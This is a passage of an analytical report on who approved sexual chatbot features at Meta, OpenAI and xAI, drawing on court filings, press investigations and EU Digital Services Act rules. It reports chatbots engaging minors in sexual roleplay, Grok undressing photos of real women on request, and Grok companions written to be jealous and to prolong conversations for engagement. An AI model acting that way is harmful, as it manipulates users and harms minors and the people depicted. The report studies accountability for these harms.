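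A meeting summary dated February 20, 2024, is the closest thing in the filing to a record of a decision. It attributes a direction to Zuckerberg, who clearly had the authority to give one. According to the summary, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed", should present its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship", and should let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". Outsiders don't have the proposal, so they can't tell which restrictions he wanted to loosen or whether any of them protected minors. Racier conversation for adults is an ordinary aim for a permissive mode, and wanting it doesn't imply wanting it for children.

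The March 2024 exchange is more damaging to Meta but weaker as evidence. In it, two employees discussed "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18, and parental controls for the chatbots, which they said Zuckerberg had rejected. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision".

That last phrase passed through several people, and its meaning could have changed at each step. Zuckerberg presumably said or wrote something to the leaders of the generative AI group, they cited it to the staff asking for controls, and one of those staff described it to a colleague. Zuckerberg might have ruled out parental controls altogether, ruled them out only for the first release, or expressed a general preference that a manager with a deadline turned into a decision. Citing the chief executive is an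 effective way to end an argument, and the people who lose the argument can rarely check what he said. Still, the employees clearly believed what they were told, and the product went ahead without the controls they wanted.

The most senior objector was Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025. He wrote in an email that he thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. He worried that teenagers could end up using them mainly for sexual interaction, asked whether Meta really wanted its products "to be known for" that, and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". Reuters gives no date for the email. If Clegg sent it before the meeting of February 20, Zuckerberg may have heard the objection and overruled it. If he sent it a year later, the product was already out, and the email would be relevant to why Meta kept going.

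### Two readings of the same documents

New Mexico argued in the filing that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable guardrails. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage romantic characters.

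Both readings have support in the text, partly because they are about different things. Meta's is right about the February message, and the state doesn't rebut it in the passages Reuters quotes. The state's reading is stronger on parental controls and on romantic chatbots for teenagers, neither of which Stone's statement to Reuters addresses. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* includes a later statement from a Meta representative. On parental controls, the representative said only that the company had announced new ones in October 2025 and had now paused teenagers' access to AI characters until they were ready. The representative did not deny that Zuckerberg had rejected such controls in 2024.

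Even if Zuckerberg did give that direction in February 2024, the product did not reliably follow it. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and would engage in sexual roleplay with users of any age. A chief executive's instruction that is recorded only in a colleague's message can easily fail to reach the people who write the rules and train the models. This one would probably have been followed more reliably if someone had written it into the launch conditions and tested the product against it.

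The difference between "explicit" and "romantic" may also explain the leaked standards. A rule-writer who had heard that explicit content was off limits for younger teenagers, and that Meta should otherwise be less restrictive, might well have concluded that "romantic or sensual" conversation was allowed. This is a guess, because no public document connects the meeting of February 20 to the text that Reuters saw a year and a half later. Any connection would appear in the drafts that Hawley requested.

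None of the documents cited in the filing is a message or memo that Zuckerberg wrote himself. The state was trying to attribute the decision to him and had good reason to quote any statement of his that helped its case, so its lawyers probably had none in January 2026. He may still have written relevant messages that Meta did not have to produce, or he may have given his decisions aloud.

### What the jury decided, and what it did not

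The jury trial began a week after the filing became public and ended on March 24, 2026, with a penalty of $375 million. The chatbot messages probably had little to do with that result.

Jurors had to decide whether Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about its platforms. Meta's lawyer told them in his opening statement that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets through, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) sets out how the jury calculated the penalty. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would not have used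 it had they known. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each.

Jurors could reach that number without considering chatbots or finding who had approved anything. *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026) describes trial evidence about Zuckerberg's 2019 decision to encrypt Messenger by default and about how many child exploitation cases Meta's staff had flagged, but it doesn't mention chatbots. Damon McCoy, one of the state's experts, had studied chatbots. He cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. McCoy testified before the jury in February, but it is unclear whether jurors heard the 67% figure. The passages of his testimony that the judge later relied on concern addictive design.

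On March 4 they watched a recording of Zuckerberg's deposition, his sworn questioning before the trial, according to a caption in the Associated Press' *New Mexico seeks child safety restrictions on Meta apps and algorithms* (2026). The deposition was the obvious place to ask him what "Mark decision" referred to, but the caption does not mention chatbots, and the judgment includes nothing from Zuckerberg about them.

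Chatbots played a clearer part in the second phase, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard in May without a jury. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified on May 7 about how adults and teenagers could draw Meta's chatbots into sexualised interactions. On August 6 Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention, on top of the jury's penalty.

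Biedscheid's ruling also covered chatbots. He noted Meta's lengthy argument that teenagers constantly evade its safety tools, yet said the company had shown "exasperated surprise" that users did not use chatbots as instructed. He wrote that such misuse was "reasonably expected". He ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with minors.

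The second prohibition closely resembles what Sinha and Davis asked for in January 2024 and what Zuckerberg, on Meta's reading, directed a month later. In the chatbot part of his ruling, Biedscheid based the order on how foreseeable the misuse was. He did not cite the 2024 messages or make any finding about who had approved the companions. A court can order a company to change a product without establishing who released it in that form.

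The ruling will create some records. Meta must file a compliance report twice a year, and it may not weaken the minimum protections for teenagers that Biedscheid set out unless the state agrees in writing or the court allows it. A decision to loosen those protections would therefore leave a dated document showing an outside party's consent. The judge refused the state's request for a child safety monitor, finding its proposed standards vague. The monitor could have examined Meta's internal systems and taken confidential reports from employees, and so might have learned how the company approves such changes.

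Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the safeguards apply only in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and that the company has said it will appeal. The order's five-year term pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### Putting the seven questions to Meta

The table applies the seven questions for an approval record to the leaked standards and the messages from the lawsuit, using only public information.

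| Question | Leaked standards | Messages in the New Mexico case |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Detailed rules, but no earlier version for comparison | Romantic companions; the final launch terms are missing |
| Who approved it? | Three departments, including the chief ethicist, approved the document | Colleagues attribute directions to Zuckerberg |
| When? | Before August 2025; no date for the disputed passages | February and March 2024, with no launch approval |
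| On what evidence? | None reported | None reported from before the launch |
| Who objected, and what answer did they get? | No objections reported | Sinha, Davis and Clegg; the answers are second-hand |
| What would make Meta reverse the change? | No conditions reported | No conditions reported |
| Where is the record, and who can obtain it? | Meta has it and declined to share the update | Meta has it; a court order reached part of it |

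The leak gives the strongest evidence on the first question. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called documents of this kind "some of the best documentation out there" of how such systems can be expected to behave (Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, a note on the Reuters report). A finished rulebook records the compromises but usually not the arguments that led to them. Court discovery supplied some of those arguments, in the objectors' own words.

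The evidence row is the most worrying because no pre-launch test of the companions has become public in two years of reporting and litigation. Meta may have run many. McCoy's figure, a 67% failure rate, shows that Meta tested its chatbots at some point, but its significance depends on whether Zuckerberg saw it in February 2024 or engineers measured it in 2025.

Both sources are selective, in different ways. The leaker chose this document over others, and Reuters chose which passages to quote from more than 200 pages. Meta confirmed that the worst passages are authentic, but a reader cannot tell whether they were typical of the whole document or a handful among hundreds of sensible examples. Reuters included several refusals and prohibitions, which suggests that it was trying to be fair.

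A litigant has more power than a leaker to select documents, and a stronger motive. New Mexico's lawyers quoted messages that supported their case. They could choose only from what Meta had produced, and Meta had argued that it should produce less. Names were also redacted, including that of the employee who relayed Zuckerberg's view on explicit content, so outsiders cannot tell whether that employee heard it firsthand or from someone else. But a lawsuit, unlike a leak, lets the other side put missing context before the court.

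Stone may therefore be right about cherry-picking, and Meta is best placed to show it. The company could release the proposal that Zuckerberg found too restrictive on February 20, or the message in which a leader of the AI group first cited Zuckerberg's decision on parental controls.

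## What insiders told reporters about OpenAI and xAI

Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI and xAI handled sexual features comes from current and former employees who talked to reporters, many anonymously. This is weaker evidence than the messages New Mexico obtained from Meta, because it is usually a reporter's summary of what somebody remembers rather than a record written at the time. But it covers a kind of case that the Meta papers don't, in which a company announced a permissive mode and then held it back.

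That mode was OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Over roughly the same period, xAI shipped the flirtatious companion Ani, the Spicy setting and an image editor inside X, a social network with the same owner. The reporting only partly supports the conclusion that OpenAI had the better approval process, since OpenAI's advisers had no power to stop the mode and it is unclear who did stop it.

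### Altman announces the mode

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that in December the company would allow "even more, like erotica for verified adults", as quoted by The Independent. He cited a principle of treating adult users like adults. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, he also wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, claims for which an approver would want evidence.

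Altman gave his staff no warning of the post, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Tangermann, drawing on the same report, wrote that the promise blindsided many staff members and executives. Since he wrote "many" and not "all", a small group may have already agreed on the plan. But if the executives who would have had to build and check the mode learned of it from the post on X, the company announced a launch month before most of its own review could have happened.

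Altman's post is closer to a sign-off than Musk's later remark about R-rated films, because it sets the condition that only verified adults would get the erotica. But it has the same gaps, and Altman did not say which risks he was accepting. He may have meant it as a statement of intent, with the real approval to follow.

The next day he defended the plan against critics, including the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group. He wrote that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and that giving people a lot of freedom in how they use AI is an important part of its mission. Fortune (2025) reported that he also promised to keep blocking content that harms others and to respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis. In a separate Fortune (2025) report, he compared the plan to society's boundaries around R-rated films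 and said OpenAI would give adults more freedom while setting new limits for teenagers.

This argument is reasonable. Adults can buy erotic novels, and a company that refuses to write anything similar is imposing its taste on a very large number of people. The comparison with films works less well for the risk that most worried OpenAI's advisers, because a film doesn't reply to viewers or adapt to what they said last week. Altman also had a commercial reason. According to the Journal, he suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

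The plan may also have needed a new written rule. OpenAI said the plan built on the existing Model Spec, but The Independent read that month's Spec more strictly and reported that it disallowed erotica except in settings such as educational, medical or historical ones. If that reading is right, somebody would have had to approve a change to the Spec as well as the launch.

### A council that could only advise

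A few hours before Altman's post, OpenAI had introduced a panel of outside experts in psychology, psychiatry and how people use computers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the council had no veto, and the company never suggested that it did.

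The announcement also says that OpenAI had consulted some of these experts individually while developing parental controls, asking which controls to build first and how to word the message a parent receives when a teenager seems to be in distress. That is useful advice about a feature the company had already decided to build. The council had met for the first time the week before, and OpenAI planned regular meetings on how its AI should behave in "complex or sensitive situations", which seem to include erotica.

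OpenAI briefed the council on the adult mode in January 2026. The Decoder reports that the company had already told members it intended to go ahead despite their concerns. All of them objected, arguing that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in an unhealthy way and that minors would find ways around the protections. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

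A unanimous objection from specialists in different fields deserves a lot of weight on the question of harm. It deserves less on whether to launch, because OpenAI had asked them about well-being but not how to weigh it against the freedom of adults who would use the mode without trouble. Someone with authority had to make that judgment. A good approval record would contain the council's objection, the reply and the name of the person who replied, but only a second-hand account of the objection is public.

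OpenAI employees had also raised concerns internally about compulsive use, users drifting toward more extreme material, and the chatbot displacing real friendships and romances. The company was struggling to permit erotica while reliably blocking scenarios that involved children or a lack of consent.

The planned limits partly answer these objections. The mode would launch with text only, so it would not produce the kind of fake nude pictures that got Grok into trouble. A spokeswoman described the output as "smut rather than pornography" and told the Journal that OpenAI would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world. But leaving out images does not address dependence, and encouragement to seek other relationships may not help much when it comes from a chatbot that is playing the user's romantic partner. OpenAI may have had test results on this, but none have appeared in the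 press accounts.

Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* put the council's membership at eight at the time of the objection, but OpenAI's own page listed six members by June 2026. Two people may have left, for any number of reasons. An investigator who wanted to ask every member what happened in January would need the membership list from that month.

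### What the 12% figure measures

In December 2025 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that ChatGPT's adult mode would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 and that the company wanted to get better at predicting age first, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. This is the closest anyone at OpenAI came to publicly stating a launch condition. Simo gave no figure in the remarks Tom's Guide reported, so outsiders can't tell how much the predictions had to improve.

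OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published on January 20, describes the signals used to estimate a user's age, including the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT adds protections, including limits on sexual and romantic roleplay. If OpenAI is unsure, it defaults to the safer version. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking service.

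OpenAI gave no error rate there. The Journal reported in March that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so press accounts concluded that millions of teenagers could have reached the erotic chats. According to Engadget, OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

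Both parts of that reply may be true, but neither shows whether 12% is acceptable for this purpose. The error rate also depends on how much evidence OpenAI requires before it treats someone as an adult. If it requires more, fewer minors get through, but more adults get the teenage version. Anyone approving the mode would need to see both error rates at the chosen setting, the date of the test and a description of the accounts tested. The published figure comes with none of these, and "at one point" suggests that the rate has since changed.

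The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), an account of a Financial Times report, gives a second figure for the error rate, about 10%, and describes it as one user in ten being misclassified. This could be the same result, rounded, or it could be a different measurement that counts adults whom the system mistook for teenagers, which would not be comparable with the Journal's 12%.

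Reports also differ on whether a teenager misclassified as an adult would have faced another check before reaching the erotica. Altman had promised it to "verified" adults, and ChatGPT's app code referred to age verification for users over 18, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. But The Next Web wrote that OpenAI relied on prediction instead of firm identity checks. If every user had been required to prove their age before turning the mode on, far fewer than 12% of minors would probably have got in. If the mode had worked like the January system, in which only people classed as minors have a reason to send a selfie, a teenager misclassified as an adult would have faced no further check.

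OpenAI was already using age prediction when the Journal published the figure, so somebody had accepted some error rate for the January rollout. In that rollout, a teenager mistaken for an adult missed out on extra protections. With an adult mode, the same mistake could give that teenager access to explicit conversations. An approval for the first use would not cover the second, even if the software and its error rate were identical.

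### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy, so the rules for an adult mode were close to the centre of her job. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to the Journal's report, carried by The Currency. The company told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the Journal the allegation was "absolutely false".

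The Journal's anonymous sources said that OpenAI's safety VP had voiced opposition to the adult mode before she lost her job. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, OpenAI praised her contributions and said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised at the company.

The order of events doesn't establish that one caused the other. Many people at OpenAI reportedly had doubts about the mode, and there is no report that the company dismissed others for voicing them. In the statement the Journal published, Beiermeister denied the discrimination allegation but did not say that the mode was the real reason. OpenAI's denial is clear, but the company is a party to the dispute and has not published the findings it acted on.

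The public doesn't know what Beiermeister objected to, whether she objected in writing, or who answered her. These gaps matter more for understanding the mode's approval than who is right about her dismissal. She might have opposed the whole idea, or only a launch before age prediction improved. OpenAI presumably still has any memo she wrote, but if she gave her reasons only in meetings, the company lost its best witness to them when she left.

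### How the launch stopped

In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed adult mode. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", including intelligence and personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reproduced the statement, which does not mention the council or the error rate. Later in March, the Journal still expected a launch in about a month, according to Tangermann.

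Around March 25, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. The company confirmed this to the newspaper, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. OpenAI said it would not decide about the product until it had studied, over the long term, how erotic conversations and emotional attachment to a chatbot affect people. This reason is much closer to the council's objection than the one OpenAI had given three weeks earlier.

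The Financial Times' sources described several pressures at once. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included such content, the models also generated illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI was also narrowing its product range, and shut down its video generator, Sora, in the same week.

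The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive. That is plausible, but the Financial Times's sources said only that some investors had asked the question. The council's advice may have mattered too, though OpenAI kept working on the mode for about two months after hearing it. If the council had held a veto, the project would have ended in January. Instead, the people who objected had to wait until engineering problems and commercial doubts also gave OpenAI reasons to stop.

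None of these accounts identifies who decided to shelve the mode. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* reports that OpenAI, asked for comment, told the news agency AFP that it had "nothing further to add". A decision to stop needs a record almost as much as a decision to launch does, because someone may later want to start again. OpenAI has said that research should come first, but it has not said what findings would count for or against the mode, or who would judge.

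As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears to have neither launched nor ruled out the adult mode. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian regional newspaper, reported on September 6 that the mode had no launch date but had not been cancelled. The article named no source. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, a help page from about the same time, slightly supports this report because it explains what adults gain without mentioning an adult mode.

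The help page describes a "Reduce sensitive content" setting that adults can turn on for extra safeguards. If OpenAI ever relaxed its rules on erotica in the ordinary adult version of ChatGPT, it would be loosening a default, and an investigator might have no launch day to ask about.

### Preparing Grok for sexual material

The main account of xAI's decisions is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The reporters obtained documents and interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some of these sources spoke anonymously. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment, and X did not respond to a separate one, so there is no company version of most of these events.

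The earliest document is a waiver from the spring of 2025, in which xAI asked members of its human data team to pledge to work with profane and sexual content. Musk formally left his post in the US government weeks later. The team oversees the "AI tutors" who label Grok's outputs to improve the model. The waiver included a warning that the material could be traumatising or cause psychological stress. Two former employees confirmed receiving it and the Post obtained a copy, so it is some of the firmest evidence in the story.

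According to three sources, xAI's labelling rules originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two said that this had changed by the summer of 2025. The change makes it more likely that xAI intended to let Grok produce sexual material. The waiver alone would not show this, because a company that wants its model to refuse sexual requests also needs people to look at them, and it would be right to warn those people first.

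One person who worked on the image generator was told it was fine to label AI-generated nude images. Another, who worked on audio, said that the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. A manager said that while the team was training Grok to take part in such conversations, it received a stream of explicit recordings, some from people talking to the chatbot in their Teslas. xAI's human resources department told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

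This is good evidence that xAI deliberately prepared for sexual content and began doing so before it released Ani and Spicy that summer. The waiver and the hiring note are also the kind of documents a company produces after it has made a decision. Someone in human resources or the legal department wrote the waiver because someone else wanted the work done. The tutors who signed it accepted a risk to themselves but had no say in the risk to the public.

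The instructions for xAI's companions reveal more about what the company wanted. The Post obtained and verified source code from Grok's website in which xAI told the companion Ani to be extremely jealous, to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be sexually forward. xAI told another companion to create a "magnetic, unforgettable connection" and to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if a conversation stalled. xAI wrote the jealousy and flirting into the product, so a jailbreak can't explain them.

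Two sources said Musk was promoting a new measure in meetings at the time, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. Instructions to keep a stalled conversation going fit well with the goal of increasing that time, but no published document connects the two. An engineer could have written the instructions because Musk asked for them, to please him, or because most companion apps do something similar. xAI's code history would probably show who added them, but it might not show that anyone approved them, since at least one xAI employee had already changed Grok's public instructions that February without asking for confirmation.

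xAI sent the waiver before Musk had formally left government, which makes it harder to attribute all the loosening to his return from Washington. But the Post also describes him as a visible presence at the company from early spring, so he may have been behind the waiver anyway. In *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, Dodds wrote that insiders traced the problem to "the very top", but that article largely retells the Post's investigation, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

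### Nobody to call at xAI

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people in similar roles. The small size of xAI's team may be less relevant to Ani and Spicy, because the team's job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons. Like the panel that reviews catastrophic risks at OpenAI, even a much larger team might have had no formal part in approving a flirtatious companion.

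The few senior leaders at xAI who handled product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour are the people most likely to have approved Grok's sexual features or refused to. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. The same month, xAI built its image editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. The Post does not report why the three left or what they thought of that launch.

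X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that xAI's tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might break the law. They also knew that X's defences would not catch such images. X typically found child abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, and a newly edited picture would not match anything in it.

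Two sources said that these teams had difficulty working out which team at xAI to contact. This probably means that xAI had no clear rule about who approves a feature, though it may have had one and never told X. In either case, the warnings may have reached managers at X without an approver at xAI ever having to answer them.

The messages containing the warnings may still exist, and their dates would be important, but the Post doesn't give them. It reports that in June 2025 a post on X about Grok undressing photographs of real women received more than 27 million views. The companies therefore had public notice of the problem by December, whether or not the internal warnings got through.

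Releasing the December editor was also a different kind of decision from releasing Spicy, because users did not have to turn the editor on. Its treatment of pictures of real people was therefore a default, which even a careful approval of Spicy, with tests and a named approver, would not have covered. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that has long criticised Musk's companies, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images with the editor in the eleven days from December 29, including some 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Investigations in California, Britain and the European Union followed.

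### What Musk said Grok may do

Musk's public statements from January 2026 are the closest thing to a company account. He said that with the "not safe for work" setting on, American users could generate "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film. He said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, because its operating principle was to obey the law of each country or state, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts led to something unexpected, the company would fix the bug immediately. He also said he was not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok.

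Musk's statement about nudity makes clear what the mode permits, and he plainly had the authority to permit it. But he made the statement about five months after Spicy launched, in the middle of a scandal. It describes the rule as he saw it then, which may not be the rule that somebody approved in August.

His explanation about hacking is hard to reconcile with what one of the Post's sources saw. This person, who worked on the image generator, often came across requests to undress someone from the spring of 2025 onwards and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The estimate is based only on the requests this worker happened to see, so the true rate could be quite different. Still, people who type a plain request and usually get what they ask for are not hacking. If the estimate is even roughly right, Grok normally behaved this way at the time, and staff were in a position to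 know it.

A rule that Grok obeys local law also requires somebody to decide what the law allows. After the scandal, X announced that it would block edited images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that American users could still make such images in the app. The fix may have been slow, or somebody may have judged that the images were legal in the United States. In the second case, a lawyer or an executive made a decision about real women's photographs, and there should be a record of it.

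Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, told the Post that he was "intimately involved" with Grok's programming and its outputs. She said he often showed her messages in which he told xAI's engineers to make it more "based", slang for admirably bold or politically incorrect. She has good reason to be hostile, since she is in a custody dispute with him and has sued xAI over sexualised images of herself. The word "based" also doesn't necessarily refer to sex. But a court could check her account, because if Musk gave engineers instructions by text message, part of the record of decisions about Grok is on his phone and theirs.

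### Who could have refused

The published accounts do not describe an adviser or safety team at either company with the power to block a sexual feature. OpenAI's council could object, and reporters learned what its members said because the company had given them a meeting where they could speak. X's safety staff had no equivalent at xAI. This difference probably made it easier for doubts about OpenAI's mode to build up over several months. Musk and Altman could each presumably have stopped a launch, but both had reasons to want one. Grok had been dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps, and it rose into the top ten during the scandal.

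No formal approval has surfaced in either case, but the gap is more serious for xAI. OpenAI never launched its adult mode, so a final sign-off may never have existed. Somebody at xAI did release Ani, Spicy and the editor on X to the public, and the approval for each might have been a signed document, a message from Musk or a spoken remark.

People who objected to a feature and then left have more reason to talk to reporters than people who approved it and stayed, but they often know only that the decision went against them. At OpenAI, the Journal's and the Financial Times' sources could describe the arguments but apparently not the decision that settled them. The Post found people at xAI who had received the waiver and labelled the images, and people at X who had sent the warnings, but it does not appear to have found anyone who approved a launch.

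## What regulators can demand and what the law requires companies to keep

Reporters, who had to rely on people willing to talk, could not find out who approved Grok's sexual features. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can enter a large platform's offices, copy its files and question its staff. Those powers are useful only if the company wrote something down and still has it. Laws in Europe and the United States now require many AI companies to assess risks and keep some of the results, but none of the main ones clearly requires a company to record who approved an adult mode.

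### The duty to assess Grok before release

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. X is one of these, and the duties extend to Grok because X built the chatbot into its service.

Article 34 of the Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, requires X to assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, harm to minors and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. X must also do an assessment before it deploys any functionality "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Article 34 contains no test for what counts as critical, so X makes the first judgement.

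If X's staff decide that a planned feature meets that description, they have to assess how severe and how probable each harm is, and how the feature's design, the moderation system and X's own terms affect the risk. Article 34 also specifically requires them to analyse intentional manipulation of the service. Musk blamed "adversarial hacking" of prompts for unexpected results, but even if a jailbreak caused a bad image, X would still have needed to consider jailbreaks before launch.

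The next step is to reduce the risks. Article 35 lists possible measures, including testing, redesign, age verification and better internal documentation, and the company chooses what is proportionate. As soon as platforms complete their reports, they send them to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where they are established, according to the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*. For X, that is the Irish regulator.

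X must preserve the "supporting documents" for at least three years after performing the assessment, and hand them over on request. The Commission can impose fines for longer than that, until five years after the infringement or, if it is a continuing one, five years after it stops. An inspection or a request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. A company could therefore lawfully discard its file on a feature two years before the Commission lost the power to fine it over that feature, unless somebody had ordered it to keep the file.

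Article 34 doesn't specify the supporting documents. They would presumably include test results and the analysis behind the conclusions. They might include an email in which a manager accepted those conclusions, but a company could reasonably argue that the decision to launch is separate from the assessment. The Act comes closest to requiring a sign-off in Article 41, under which a platform's management body must approve its strategies and policies for managing these risks and review them at least once a year. X's directors could meet that requirement by approving a general strategy in the spring, without ever hearing about an image editor in December.

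A larger gap in the three-year rule is that it covers only documents that support an assessment, so a company that never made an assessment doesn't have to keep anything under it.

### The order to keep Grok's documents

On January 8, 2026, the European Commission told X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok for the rest of the year. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had doubts about X's compliance and might need access to the documents, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The order extended one from 2025 about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (2026) described the 2026 order as preventive, and no investigation of Grok's images was open yet.

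Under Article 72, the Commission can order a platform to keep any documents the Commission considers necessary for judging compliance. This power covers much more than the three-year rule because the documents don't have to support an assessment. An order to keep everything about Grok would cover launch tickets, chat messages and a manager's one-line approval.

The order could not bring back anything X had already deleted, and Spicy had launched five months earlier, in August. No public source describes X's deletion settings, but if its staff used a chat channel like Fernhill's, which deleted messages after 90 days, their messages about the launch would have disappeared by November. Discussions about the image editor that xAI built into X in December were only weeks old, so they probably had a better chance of surviving.

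It is also unclear how far the order applies to xAI. The Commission addressed it to X, and Article 72 refers to "the provider" of the platform. X's safety staff had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI, which suggests that any approval was given there and that the paperwork, if it exists, may be there too. The Commission could also seek it under Article 69, which lets it inspect the premises of other companies that hold relevant information, examine records in any medium and ask any member of staff to explain them. An official could ask an engineer at whose instruction they switched the editor on. But this power does not stop a company from deleting files before the inspectors arrive.

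If X breaks the retention order, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover. The Commission cannot impose daily penalties for this, as it can to force a company to answer questions or admit inspectors.

The order expires on December 31, 2026, and no extension had become public by early December. The Commission could still extend it at short notice, as it did with the earlier order. If it lapses, the three-year rule will still cover the documents behind any assessment, and the American lawsuits over Grok give its owner separate reasons to keep relevant files. But the papers that would show who wanted a feature and who warned against it are the ones X could most easily argue are not "supporting documents".

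### A possible missing assessment

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on January 26. It said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks of manipulated sexual images "seem to have materialised". The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether X carried out a separate, ad hoc risk assessment of those functions before deploying them and sent the report to the Commission.

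The second part is more useful for reconstructing the approval, because X either has a dated report or does not. A report dated before the launch would show what the company knew when it went ahead, while one written in January, after the scandal, would show only what the company was prepared to say by then. The report might not identify anyone who read it.

None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a potential risk, according to Suzanne Vergnolle, who studies the DSA, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). She examined the legal and technical links between the platform and the chatbot, which comes in three variants, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in either case.

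Three reports from X omit Grok altogether, which is good evidence that X left the chatbot out of its regular assessments. X had offered Grok to its users since 2023, so the timing of the December editor cannot explain the omission. The reports are weaker evidence that X never assessed the editor itself. An annual report written before December could not have covered it, and X could have sent the Commission an ad hoc report that has not been published, since platforms publish their assessments only after the yearly audit.

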